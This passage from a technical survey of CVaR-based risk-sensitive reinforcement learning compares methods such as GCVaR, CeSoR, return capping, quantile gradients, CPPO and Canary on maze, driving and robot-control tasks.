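The gradient can also vanish, because each trajectory's weight is its distance from the estimated quantile. Suppose all 20 runs in a batch take route A, which ends in a collision 5% of the time, and α = 0.1. In 36% of such batches (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), no run collides, so every return and the quantile equal 10, and every weight is zero. Another 26% of batches have two or more collisions. These give no gradient either, because the two lowest returns tie at −100. The gradient is nonzero only when exactly one run collides. If one of the 20 runs instead takes route B, the safe route, while the others all succeed on route A,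 the run on route B has the lowest return, and the update makes route B less likely.

A larger batch would fix this example, since the zeros occur by chance in sampling. At α = 0.04, however, the objective itself is flat when *p*, the policy's probability of taking route A, is at least 0.8. The policy collides in a fraction 0.05*p* of its runs, so in this range collisions fill the entire worst 4% and the CVaR is −100.

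Greenberg and colleagues call such a flat stretch a tail barrier: the worst fraction β of returns all have the same value. If β is larger than α, the true gradient is zero, and training can move only when a batch happens to contain so few of these runs that the estimated quantile lands above the barrier. They prove that the probability of this happening at any point in *n* updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

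With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 trajectories per update, the probability of escape is below one in ten million even over a million updates. Larger batches reduce it further, because escape depends on an error in the estimated quantile. In the Guarded Maze, up to 90% of GCVaR's episodes reached neither the guard nor the goal and scored exactly −32.

### Starting risk-neutral and staging bad luck

The simplest way around a tail barrier is to begin with a risk level of 1, where every trajectory counts, and lower it gradually. Greenberg and colleagues use the schedule

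$$\alpha'_m = \max\Big\{\alpha,\; 1 - (1-\alpha)\,\frac{m}{\rho M}\Big\}$$

where *m* is the current update, *M* is the total number of updates and ρ = 0.8. With a target of α = 0.05, the level is 0.525 after 40% of training and reaches 0.05 after 80%.

This schedule, though, teaches the robot to ignore risk early in training, and the robot may not unlearn that. In the two-route example, the CVaR at level α′ increases with *p* when *p* is above (1 − α′)/0.95. At α′ = 1 that holds for every policy, so training moves towards route A. By the time the level has fallen to 0.1, the policy may already be stuck on the false peak at route A described in the previous section.

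The second half of the method, which they call CeSoR, is meant to prevent this by making bad conditions common from the start. It uses the cross-entropy method, an established technique for sampling rare events. The designer first describes the controllable part of the environment's randomness by a distribution with adjustable parameters, such as the probability that a guard is present and the average payment. Each update then has four steps:

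1. Draw 80% of the batch's conditions from the adjusted distribution and 20% from the original one.
2. Run the policy under these conditions and record the returns.
3. Refit the adjustable distribution to the conditions of the worst runs, using importance weights to correct for the altered sampling. At first "worst" means roughly the lowest fifth of the batch, which leaves enough data for the fit.
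4. Update the policy at the current level α′, with the same importance weights.

The fixed 20% is there in case different conditions become dangerous as the policy improves. The policy never observes the conditions directly, and the designer does not need to know in advance which ones are harmful.

In the Guarded Maze, the robot needed both the sampler and the schedule to learn the long path. With the schedule alone, it learned the short path. With the sampler alone, training failed to learn from good strategies, just as it did with GCVaR. Greenberg and colleagues explain that the schedule exposes the optimiser to good strategies while the sampler keeps the policy cautious.

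This explanation seems incomplete. Exact importance weights leave the expected gradient unchanged however often the sampler produces a guard, so better sampling should reduce the noise without adding caution. But the implementation clips the weights to between 1/5 and 5. If a sampler raised the collision rate on route A from 5% to 50%, each collision would have a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.1, so collisions would count about as much as if 10% of runs ended in one. Some of the method's caution may come from this clipping.

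The other two tests were a driving game and a server-allocation problem. In the driving game, a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader picks an action every 1.5 seconds, and each action has a 0.002 probability of being an emergency brake, so about 4% of episodes contain one. At α = 0.01, CeSoR's CVaR cost was 28% lower than the baselines'. Its car kept a larger distance from the leader and avoided the rare accidents of the risk-neutral policy. GCVaR had a worse CVaR than even the risk-neutral policy. In the server problem, GCVaR always ran eight servers, while CeSoR ran five by default and added more when requests peaked.

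The sampler works only if someone can control the conditions, which is usually easy in a simulator. On real roads, one can choose the hour and the route but not how other drivers behave. The sampler also helps less when the controllable conditions account for only part of the randomness.

### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

A cautious driver on an empty road behaves much like any other driver. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, build on this observation and need no control over the environment. They write the policy as a mixture:

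$$\pi(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s) + (1 - w(s))\,\pi^{n}(a \mid s)$$

Here π<sup>n</sup> is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and *w*(*s*) is the probability of using π′ in state *s*. The CVaR gradient trains only *w* and π′. π<sup>n</sup> learns from every stored trajectory through implicit Q-learning, which learns a policy from recorded data. Because π<sup>n</sup> leads the robot towards high rewards early on, fewer runs end with the same low return, and the tail of the return distribution is less likely to be flat.

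Their example is a maze in which each step costs one point and the goal is worth 10. One red cell on the shortest path adds noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 30. The risk-neutral policy goes through the red cell, and the best policy for a small α goes around it. In almost every cell along the longer path, however, both policies take the same action, and they differ only at the start. After training, *w* was high only near the starting cell. Luo and colleagues supplied a precomputed risk-neutral policy in this maze, so the test shows that the mixture can learn the right correction to that policy, but not that it can learn the policy and the correction together.

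They also report that the mixture learned a cautious policy in some tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics research, where GCVaR learned nothing reasonable. The method depends on the risk-neutral and cautious policies agreeing in most states. If the safe route and the fast route diverge at the first junction and never rejoin, the risk-neutral part selects bad actions along the whole safe route. Luo and colleagues also found that using a deep network trained in advance as the risk-neutral part often led to a worse cautious policy than using one that learned during training.

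### Weighting rewards by the chance of a bad ending

Two runs may be almost identical until the last second, when one robot clips a kerb and the other misses it. GCVaR learns from one and discards the other. Kim and Min (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization via Predictive CVaR Policy Gradient*, instead weight each reward by its predicted contribution to the objective. A separately trained predictor estimates the probability *f* that the run will end in the tail, given the current state *s*<sub>t</sub> and the reward collected so far, *k*<sub>t</sub>. The new reward is

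$$\hat r_t = f(s_t, k_t)\, r_t$$

If a robot earns a reward of 4 when its chance of ending in the tail is 30%, the training procedure counts the reward as 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, whether or not the run ends in the tail.

GCVaR multiplies a reward by 1 if the trajectory ends in the tail and by 0 if it does not. This method works because replacing that 0 or 1 with the probability of ending in the tail leaves the average the same, provided that the probability takes into account everything known once the reward has arrived. The replacement also removes the noise from later events. Each step then has its own reward, so a standard risk-neutral algorithm can optimise the policy using all the trajectories.

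The method depends on the predictor being accurate for combinations of state and collected reward that shift as the policy changes. The tail also moves during training, which changes the event to be predicted. The method did badly in a rival team's tests, described below. *Predictive CVaR Q-learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) has since extended the idea to Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state. Its new value function is recursive, like the ordinary one, so it too can learn from every trajectory.

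### Capping the return

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every trajectory but cut off any return above a cap. The idea follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR as a maximum over *y*. Suppose that one already knew the best *y*, which is the VaR of the optimal policy, and call it *q*. With *y* fixed at *q*, the only part of the formula that depends on the policy is the expected shortfall, E[(*q* − *X*)⁺]. Since *q* − (*q* − *X*)⁺ equals min(*X*, *q*), reducing the shortfall is the same as solving

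$$\max_{\pi}\; E\big[\min(X, q)\big]$$

This is an ordinary expected-return problem with a capped return. Mead and colleagues prove by a different argument that any policy that solves it is also optimal for CVaR.

A good run now counts as evidence that its actions lead at least as high as the cap. Only the surplus above the cap is lost. But a reward at the very end of a run makes it hard to tell which actions were responsible, so they spread the capped return over the steps. Let *k*<sub>t</sub> be the reward collected up to and including step *t*. The adjusted reward is the change in the capped total:

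$$\tilde r_t = \min(k_t, q) - \min(k_{t-1}, q)$$

When the adjusted rewards are added up, the intermediate capped totals cancel, leaving min(*X*, *q*) minus a constant that is zero if the cap *q* is positive. For example, rewards of 3, 4 and 5 give running totals of 3, 7 and 12. Under a cap of 8, the capped totals are 3, 7 and 8, so the adjusted rewards are 3, 4 and 1. If the fourth reward is −6, the running total falls from 12 to 6, but the adjusted reward is only −2 because the first 4 points lost were above the cap.

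The value of an action therefore depends on how much reward the robot has already collected, and Mead and colleagues give the policy this running total as an extra input. The cancellation also requires a discount factor of 1.

In the example with two routes, the optimal policy at α = 0.1 always takes route B, so the correct cap is 3. Under this cap, route A has an expected return of 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 100 = −2.15, and a policy that takes it with probability *p* has an expected return of 3 − 5.15*p*. The false peak near *p* = 1 is gone, and gradient ascent leads to route B from any starting point.

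Of course, nobody knows the optimal policy's VaR before training. Mead and colleagues estimate it from the current policy and move the cap part of the way towards the new estimate after each update:

$$C \leftarrow C + \eta\,\big(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha - C\big)$$

with η between 0.2 and 0.8 in their experiments. This estimate can confirm a mistake. A policy that takes route A in 97% of runs has a VaR of 10. A cap of 10 removes nothing, because no return is higher, so the robot continues to favour route A and the estimate stays at 10. In this example any cap above about 8.4 leads to the wrong route.

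A cap that is too low removes differences that matter. Under a cap of 0, a route with a guaranteed return of 0 would be as good as route B. If the cap equals the return of a robot that achieves nothing, the gradient vanishes again. Mead and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the cap. The CVaR of any known policy is a safe minimum, because it cannot exceed the optimal policy's CVaR, which cannot exceed the optimal policy's VaR. They usually set the minimum slightly above the CVaR of a robot that does nothing. In their version of the Guarded Maze, a robot that never reaches the goal scores −161, and the minimum was −151.

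They tried three minimum caps in each environment, and the results only partly matched the theory. The optimal policy's own VaR worked best in a betting game but worst in both mazes, where the robot settled on the short path and never found the long one. Their explanation is that a low cap makes path length irrelevant at first, which leaves the robot free to explore. Training may therefore miss the right policy even when the cap is correct and guarantees that this policy is the best one. In Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a simulated craft fires its engines to land on a pad, the do-nothing minimum gave inconsistent results. They instead used the CVaR of a trained risk-neutral policy, which took another 400,000 steps to obtain.

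Their main baseline was a stronger version of the tail-only method. It applies PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy, to the worst α of trajectories. The results were as follows:

- In the betting game, a player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Betting everything each time has the highest mean but loses all the tokens in about 74% of games. At α = 0.2, return capping beat both tail-only methods, and GCVaR learned to bet almost nothing.
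- In a road-navigation task at α = 0.05, a highway costs 6.4 on average and 18 at worst, while a lane costs 7.3 on average and never more than 8. Tail-only PPO did about as well as return capping in six of eight runs with different random seeds. In the other two it never learned to reach the goal, and the main comparison leaves these two out.
- In a maze with continuous positions, also at α = 0.05, all six runs of return capping found the long path. Two of the six runs of tail-only PPO did, and no run of GCVaR reached the goal at all. In a maze made of discrete cells, at α = 0.2, tail-only PPO found the long path reliably but took about twice as many steps.

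### Adding a gradient for the quantiles

CVaR is the average of the quantiles below α, so a method that raises those quantiles also raises CVaR. Unlike CVaR, quantiles can be optimised one step at a time, for reasons that belong to the section on planning. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use this to get a learning signal from every transition. They maximise

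$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) + \omega\,E_{\beta \sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(X)\big]$$

The weight ω sets how much of the update comes from GCVaR and how much from a second estimator based on quantiles. It doesn't change the objective, because both terms have the same value.

The second estimator builds on *Q-learning for quantile MDPs* (2025), by Hau, Delage and colleagues, which Luo and Delage extend. Let *q*(*s*, α, *a*) be the highest α-quantile of the future return that the robot can reach after taking action *a* in state *s*. It satisfies

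$$q(s,\alpha,a) = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s', u, a')\Big]$$

where *s*′ is the next state and *u* is a random number drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Evaluating a distribution's quantile function at such a random number produces a random draw from that distribution. The bracket is therefore a random sample of what may follow, with the best action chosen separately for each level *u*.

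One cannot read a quantile off a single sample, but one can adjust an estimate until it is a quantile. In its simplest form, the update after each observed transition is

$$q(s,\alpha,a) \leftarrow q(s,\alpha,a) + \chi\,\Big(\alpha - \mathbf{1}\big\{\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u,a') < q(s,\alpha,a)\big\}\Big)$$

with step size χ. At α = 0.1, a sample above the current estimate raises it by 0.1χ and a sample below lowers it by 0.9χ. The two movements balance when one sample in ten falls below, which is the definition of the 10% quantile. Hau and colleagues use a smoothed version of this rule to prove convergence. The update needs no complete trajectories and no sorting, so nothing goes to waste.

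To act on these values, the robot has to keep track of its level. Suppose it starts at level 0.1 with a quantile value of 10, and its first reward is 4. Without discounting, it still needs 6. If 6 is the 30% quantile of the best return available from the next state, the robot continues at level 0.3, so it can be less careful after this good start.

This procedure works when a table can hold all the values, but Luo and Delage consider it hard to learn reliably with neural networks. They instead train a Markovian policy and use the changing level only to compute the update. Each trajectory starts at a random level between 0 and α. The update makes an action slightly more likely if its outcome exceeds the current quantile and much less likely if it falls short. Good runs therefore contribute to the update, and a flat tail in the batch no longer stops learning.

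They leave open whether the quantile update for Markovian policies converges from an arbitrary starting point. If ω shrinks to zero during training, the method becomes plain GCVaR and has the same guarantees. They shrank ω to zero in two of their three tests but held it at 0.5 in the third, a maze. Their value network has only ten quantile levels (0.05, 0.15 and so on). At the maze's risk level of 0.1, only one of these lies in the tail, so the quantile term in effect optimises a single VaR, which ignores how bad the outcomes beyond it are.

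### Do the papers agree on a ranking?

Luo and Delage compared their method with GCVaR, the mixture policy, Kim and Min's reweighting and return capping. Each method used 20 trajectories per update and ten random seeds. Luo and Delage tested the methods on the maze with a noisy red cell at α = 0.1, and on Lunar Lander and a balancing pendulum at α = 0.2. They report learning curves instead of final scores. Two of the three tasks overlap with those of Mead and colleagues, whose results are in the 2025 columns below.

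| Method | Maze, 2025 | Maze, 2026 | Lunar Lander, 2025 | Lunar Lander, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCVaR | no run reached the goal | failed | found no successful policy | slow to reach high returns |
| Mixture policy | not tested | not tested | became risk-neutral | slightly better than GCVaR |
| Predictive reweighting | not tested | early progress, then failed | not tested | failed |
| Return capping | safe path in all six runs | safe path in some runs only | landed on the safe side | high return, but not reliably on the safe side |
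| CVaR plus quantiles | not tested | safe path, quickly | not tested | highest CVaR, almost always on the safe side |

The pendulum task gives 1 point per step while the pendulum is upright, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10 whenever it is even slightly right of centre. GCVaR learned to avoid the noise, but slowly. Return capping and predictive reweighting reached high returns but didn't consistently avoid the noise. Only the new method reached high returns while consistently avoiding it.

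In each paper, the proposed method performs best. In both, GCVaR fails in these mazes and the mixture policy gains little in Lunar Lander. Return capping was reliable in the paper that introduced it but unreliable in the later paper's tests.

The settings may explain much of this. In the 2026 maze, Luo and Delage gave return capping the exact VaR of the optimal policy. In theory this is the ideal cap, but Mead and colleagues had found that it led to the short path in their own mazes. The mixture policy had a similar disadvantage in 2025, because Mead and colleagues gave it a risk-neutral policy trained in advance, which Luo and colleagues had warned against. The training setup also differed, since the 2026 tests made only one update from each batch, whereas the 2025 version of return capping used PPO.

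The tasks differ too. In the 2026 Lunar Lander, landing on the right adds noise with mean zero, so landing on the left doesn't lower the mean return. Mead and colleagues had criticised an earlier version of the task for this and added 70 points for landing on the right, so that a policy must choose between a higher mean and a safer landing. The noise in the pendulum task also has mean zero. So in two of the three tasks where the quantile method wins, a cautious policy can also have the highest mean. Luo and Delage left out other MuJoCo tasks from the mixture policy's original tests because a robot could score well there by wandering near its starting point, which makes it hard to tell whether it is avoiding risk.

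Neither comparison includes CeSoR, which Luo and Delage excluded because it needs control over the environment's randomness. Training robots in simulation usually allows that control, but it is unclear whether deliberately creating bad conditions works better there than capping returns or adding quantiles.

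## CVaR as a constraint on an otherwise ordinary objective

The methods described so far maximise CVaR. The alternative is to maximise expected return, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but accept only policies whose worst runs are good enough on average.

The constraint can apply to the return itself or to a separate cost, such as energy used or damage done. Let *D* be the total cost of a run and write *Z* = −*D*, so that the bad tail is still the lower one. With a limit *d*, the problem is

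$$\max_\theta\; E[X] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) \ge -d$$

At α = 0.1, the most expensive tenth of runs may cost at most *d* on average.

### What a limit changes

A CVaR constraint is useful when performance and harm are measured in different units and the limit is set externally, for instance by a battery's capacity or a repair budget. Combining the two in one reward requires the designer to choose an exchange rate between minutes saved and damage done, whereas with a constraint the algorithm works out the rate. Good runs also count towards the objective, unlike when CVaR is the objective. The route that returned 3 in 80% of runs and 1,000 in the rest tied with route B under CVaR, but it is easily the better choice under a constraint that both routes meet.

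Maximising CVaR and constraining it can lead to quite different policies. In the invented example with routes A and B, the policy with the highest CVaR at α = 0.1 always takes the safe route B. Suppose the designer instead maximises the mean and requires a CVaR of at least −20. A policy that takes route A with probability *p* has a mean of 3 + 1.5*p* and, for *p* up to about 0.947, a CVaR of 3 − 51.5*p*. The mean increases with *p*, so the best policy uses the largest *p* the constraint allows, which is about 0.45. The robot then takes the risky route on almost half of its trips, because a CVaR above −20 does not improve the objective. If the limit were −45, the robot would always take route A.

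### Putting a price on violations

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, solve the constrained problem by gradient steps, extending an algorithm that Chow and Ghavamzadeh had published in 2014. They start from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR as a maximum over *y*. The constraint holds exactly when at least one value of *y* satisfies

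$$y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[(y - Z)^+\big] \ge -d$$

so one can search for *y* and the policy together. A Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 then turns the constraint into a price:

$$L(\theta, y, \lambda) = E[X] + \lambda\Big( y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[(y - Z)^+\big] + d \Big)$$

The algorithm maximises *L* over θ and *y* and minimises it over λ. In each iteration it runs the policy *N* times and makes three updates, with step sizes ζ<sub>y</sub>, ζ<sub>θ</sub> and ζ<sub>λ</sub>:

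$$y \leftarrow y + \zeta_y\,\lambda\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\{Z_i \le y\}\Big)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \zeta_\theta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau_i)\,\Big(X_i - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(y - Z_i)^+\Big)$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \zeta_\lambda\Big(y - \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i} (y - Z_i)^+ + d\Big)$$

The first update moves the threshold *y* towards the VaR. The policy update is the ordinary policy gradient with a penalty on runs whose return falls below *y*. If α = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and *y* = −20, a run with a return of −50 falls short by 30 and receives a penalty of 30 × λ/α = 150. The multiplier λ rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while the constraint is slack.

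Unlike GCVaR's threshold, *y* carries over from one batch to the next, so runs with equal returns below it still receive a penalty. Only the penalty depends on the tail; every run contributes its return *X*<sub>i</sub>, so the policy can also learn from successes.

Chow and colleagues also give actor-critic versions, which learn a value function and update the policy after every step instead of after whole trajectories. The value function reduces the noise that long trajectories cause. For a fixed *y* and λ, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with one extra penalty at the end of the run, as long as the policy and the value function can take the cost accumulated so far as an input. They tested their methods on an optimal stopping problem and an online advertising task, neither of which involves a robot.

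### Why the updates need different speeds

For any *y* other than the VaR, the left side of the constraint is at most the true CVaR and usually below it. If the threshold *y* lags behind the VaR, a safe policy can therefore appear to violate the constraint, which pushes λ up unnecessarily. The policy also needs time to respond to a change in λ. If λ moved as fast as the policy, it could keep rising while the policy was still adapting, overshoot, and then overshoot again on the way down.

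Chow and colleagues make *y* the fastest variable and λ the slowest. All the step sizes shrink, and the ratios ζ<sub>λ</sub>/ζ<sub>θ</sub> and ζ<sub>θ</sub>/ζ<sub>y</sub> also go to zero. At iteration *k*, steps of 1/*k*<sup>0.6</sup> for *y*, 1/*k*<sup>0.8</sup> for the policy and 1/*k* for λ meet their conditions. By iteration 10,000, each variable's step is about six times that of the next slower one, and the ratio keeps growing. The proof can then treat the variables one at a time. While *y* converges, the policy and λ barely move. By the time the policy has moved appreciably, *y* is already at the VaR. The policy likewise settles before λ changes much.

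They prove that the policy converges with probability 1 to a local optimum of the constrained problem. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, runs of bounded length, a smoothly parameterised policy, and at least one policy that strictly satisfies the constraint. The limit is a local saddle point of *L*, where no small change to the policy or *y* increases *L* and no change to λ decreases it.

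However, a large λ does not always lead to a safe policy. The two-route example still has a false peak at route A. If λ starts near zero, the policy moves almost entirely to route A before λ has grown, because λ is the slowest variable. After that, raising λ only pushes the policy harder towards route A. The policy's CVaR there is −45, below the required −20, so λ never stops rising. The algorithm caps λ and doubles the cap whenever λ settles at it, so here it would keep doubling the cap forever. The convergence theorem appears to assume that λ settles below the cap.

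### CPPO

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, put the same three updates into PPO and called the result CPPO. It maximises the mean return and constrains the CVaR of that same return, rather than of a separate cost, to be at least β.

They add the constraint to make the policy robust to changes in the robot's physics and errors in its observations. They prove that the loss of return from changed physics is at most proportional to the gap in value between the best and the worst state. For errors in observations, the bound has a similar term, plus one that depends on the size of the rewards. Raising the value of the worst state would narrow the gap, but that value is hard to estimate, and optimising for it can make a policy too pessimistic. They therefore replace it with the CVaR of values over starting states,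 and then replace that with the CVaR of returns, which is never higher. The first replacement is loose, since the worst state may be one the robot never starts in.

The limit β also differs from a designer's safety limit because CPPO resets it throughout training. It is the average return of the worst *K* of the *N* runs in the previous batch, with *K*/*N* larger than α. For example, with α = 0.1 and *K*/*N* = 0.2, the worst tenth of runs must average at least the return that the worst fifth averaged in the previous batch. A policy whose returns vary but have stopped improving would always violate this, so the constraint works more like a permanent penalty on bad runs.

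Ying and colleagues bound how much the constraint can reduce the mean return, but the bound is weak. If no return exceeds *M* and the best unconstrained mean is *J*, the constrained mean is at least (*J* − (1 − α)*M*)/α. For the two routes at α = 0.1, this guarantees a mean of only −45, while always taking route B gives a mean of 3.

They trained ten policies per method on five simulated robots in MuJoCo. The average returns were:

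| Task | Plain policy gradient | Chow and Ghavamzadeh's 2014 method | PPO | CPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 13 | 7 | 3,372 | 3,515 |
| HalfCheetah | 897 | 929 | 3,245 | 3,681 |
| Walker2d | 629 | 597 | 2,946 | 3,194 |
| Swimmer | 48 | 55 | 122 | 183 |
| Hopper | 888 | 1,039 | 2,726 | 3,145 |

The 2014 method did about as well as the plain policy gradient it builds on, so most of CPPO's lead over the 2014 method probably comes from PPO. CPPO's lead over PPO is smaller and is clearest on Swimmer, while on HalfCheetah the standard deviation across policies was around 1,000 for both CPPO and PPO.

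For the disturbance tests, Ying and colleagues changed the mass of the trained robots (all but Ant), added random noise to their observations, or added small errors calculated to mislead the policy. CPPO kept higher returns than the other methods, most clearly on Swimmer and Hopper, but it also had the highest return on both before any disturbance, so the curves don't separate robustness from better overall performance. The plain policy gradient and the 2014 method lost hardly any return under disturbance. Ying and colleagues attribute this to a small gap between their best and worst states, which a robot can also have if it does badly everywhere. They report averages throughout and not the CVaR, so this early result is only indirect evidence for the constraint.

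### Too few runs inform the constraint

Tangri and Calliess (2026) argue in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that CVaR is a poor constraint when α is small. They want to limit the probability that the cost *D* exceeds its limit *d*, P(*D* > *d*) ≤ α, which is a constraint on VaR. CVaR is a common substitute because any policy that meets the CVaR constraint also meets this one.

Their objection concerns the effective sample size, the number of runs in a batch that contribute a nonzero term to the constraint estimate. For CVaR, this averages αN. They prove that the variance of the CVaR constraint gradient, divided by the squared length of the true gradient, is at least (1 − α)/(αN) for every policy. At α = 0.02 and N = 50, this bound is 0.98, so the noise is at least about as large as the gradient. Counting violations directly is even worse for a safe policy, because only runs that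 exceed the limit contribute. These might be 1% of the batch, and the share falls as the policy gets safer.

Their method, Canary, uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost, to which every run with a nonzero cost contributes. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

$$P(D \ge \mu + t) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}$$

Setting *t* = *d* − μ and requiring the right side to be at most α gives a condition that guarantees the limit on violations:

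$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1} \;\le\; d$$

If a fraction *f* of runs has any cost, the effective sample size is *fN*, which does not shrink with α. The relative variance is then proportional to 1/(*fN*), under assumptions that rule out very heavy tails and terms that nearly cancel.

Canary builds on Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy and needs a cost for every step. Canary therefore splits the squared total cost across the steps, assigning a step with cost *c* the value *c*² plus 2*c* times the cost accumulated before it. For example, if two steps have costs of 3 and then 4, they are assigned 9 and 16 + 24 = 40, which add up to 49, the square of the total cost of 7. As with CVaR, the policy needs the accumulated cost as an input. If no small update can satisfy the constraints, Canary makes one that reduces the violation.

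### The price of the substitute

At α = 0.02 the square root equals 7, so the limit must lie seven standard deviations above the mean cost. For a normal distribution, about 2.05 standard deviations would be enough for the VaR constraint and 2.42 for the CVaR constraint. Cantelli's condition is stricter because it has to hold for the worst distribution with the same mean and variance. Every policy that meets Cantelli's condition also meets the CVaR constraint, but the condition rules out many policies that are safe enough.

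Because it penalises spread, it also violates monotonicity. Suppose every run costs 10, the limit is 12 and α = 0.1, so that the square root is 3. The policy satisfies the constraint, since σ = 0. If the cost of half the runs then falls to 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 5, the left side is 20 and the policy fails, although no run's cost has risen. Both policies satisfy the CVaR constraint.

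Tangri and Calliess compared the methods at α = 0.02 with 30 random seeds each. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited energy budget. In PointGoal, a robot drives to targets past hazards, and in IcyLake, a robot crosses a small grid with icy tiles. CVaR-CPO combines CPO with a CVaR constraint and a learned distribution of costs. Each cell shows the share of runs over the limit, the share of seeds that kept that figure at 2% or less, and the average reward, all measured over the second half of training.

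| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2%, 100%, 81 | 1.1%, 87%, 4.0 | 1.6%, 87%, 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8%, 0%, 123 | 1.5%, 87%, 6.4 | 2.0%, 53%, 0.93 |
| CPPO | 4.8%, 3%, 48 | 4.5%, 47%, 7.3 | 35.4%, 0%, 1.0 |
| CPO, counting violations | 3.0%, 0%, 203 | 6.0%, 0%, 12.1 | 4.1%, 7%, 0.96 |
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4%, 0%, 1,321 | 51.2%, 0%, 69.0 | 30.8%, 0%, 1.0 |

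Canary was the most reliable method, but CVaR-CPO matched its reliability on PointGoal and earned more reward in all three tasks. CPPO did poorly even though it was the only method Tangri and Calliess tuned. On IcyLake, all twelve settings they tried ended with violations in 32% to 37% of runs, and raising λ to its cap changed nothing. This version of CPPO had a separate cost and a fixed limit, unlike the original.

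A policy that exceeds the limit in more than 2% of runs also violates the CVaR constraint, so violation rates are a fair way to judge methods that constrain CVaR. On EcoAnt, these methods failed to meet that constraint. The rates do not measure how far the bad runs exceeded the limit.

On two of the tasks, EcoAnt and PointGoal, every Canary seed ended with the Cantelli constraint violated. The limit was a median of 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations above the mean cost, respectively, instead of the required seven. The policies were safe enough only because the constraint is so strict. Some strictness was justified, since a normal distribution with the same mean and spread would have understated the violation rate on EcoAnt by a factor of about two million. Heavy tails also weaken the argument from effective sample size, because a few high-cost runs then dominate the estimate of σ. Tangri and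 Calliess bound how badly one update can violate the constraint, but the bound becomes infinite when costs are undiscounted, as they were in these tests.

Canary's advantage in sample size disappears when few runs have any cost. Collisions on route A happen in 5% of runs, so if collisions are the only cost, *f* is 0.05. At α = 0.1, Canary would then learn from no more runs than a CVaR constraint would. The case against CVaR is strongest for costs that build up in every run, such as energy use. When collisions are rare, a sampler like the one Greenberg and colleagues use addresses the shortage of runs with collisions more directly, but Tangri and Calliess did not include one in their comparison.

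## Planning for CVaR with a known model

A planner with a complete model of the task, including its transition probabilities and rewards, can compute a policy without running the robot. For the mean, it uses the Bellman recursion, which works backwards from the end of the task:

$$V(s) = \max_a \big\{\, r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[V(s')] \,\big\}$$

Here *s*′ is the next state and *V*(*s*) is the highest expected return from *s* onwards. One number per state is enough because the reward collected so far adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it never changes which action is best. Under static CVaR, the CVaR of the total return, the best action can depend on the reward collected so far.

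### Why the best action depends on the past

Suppose a delivery robot drives one leg before it reaches the junction between routes A and B. As before, route A returns 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, and route B always returns 3. On the first leg, the robot drops its cargo in 10% of runs, which lowers its return by 200. Either way, it arrives at the junction in the same physical state. The designer wants the highest CVaR at α = 0.2.

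Every run with dropped cargo is among the worst fifth, whichever route follows, so the better route after a drop is the one with the higher mean, which is A (4.5 against 3). The rest of the worst fifth consists of the worst ninth of the runs with intact cargo. At that level, the CVaR of route A is −39.5, so B is better when the cargo is intact.

| Route after dropping the cargo | Route with intact cargo | CVaR at α = 0.2 |
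|---|---|---|
| A | B | −96.25 |
| B | B | −97 |
| A | A | −117.5 |
| B | A | −118.25 |

A Markovian policy has to treat both arrivals alike, so the best one always takes B. Choosing the route at random does not help. The robot can reach −96.25 only if it remembers what happened on the first leg.

A plan that is optimal at the start can also look suboptimal later. Suppose the robot has dropped its cargo and, at the junction, computes the CVaR of the remaining trip at α = 0.2. The lost 200 lowers the return of both routes equally, so leaving it out gives −17.5 for A and 3 for B. The robot now prefers B, although its original plan was to take A in this situation. Economists call this conflict time inconsistency. A robot that replans at every step with the same α will therefore follow a policy that was not optimal under its original objective.

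Whether the original plan is better depends on what the return measures. The plan accepts a 5% chance of a collision because the run is already going badly. That is reasonable if the return is money, since the owner pays the total, but much harder to defend if the −100 stands for an injured cyclist.

### Tracking the reward still needed

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov decision processes with average-value-at-risk criteria*, made the recursion work again by adding the collected reward to the state. (Average value-at-risk is another name for CVaR.) Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula splits the problem into an outer search over *y* and an inner search over policies:

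$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_y \Big\{\, y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\min_\pi E\big[(y-X)^+\big] \Big\}$$

For a fixed *y*, the inner problem is risk-neutral. The robot earns nothing until the end of the run and then receives −(*y* − *R*)⁺, where *R* is the total reward it has collected. Let *b* be *y* minus the reward collected so far, which is the amount still needed to reach *y*. Without discounting, the recursion over *T* steps is

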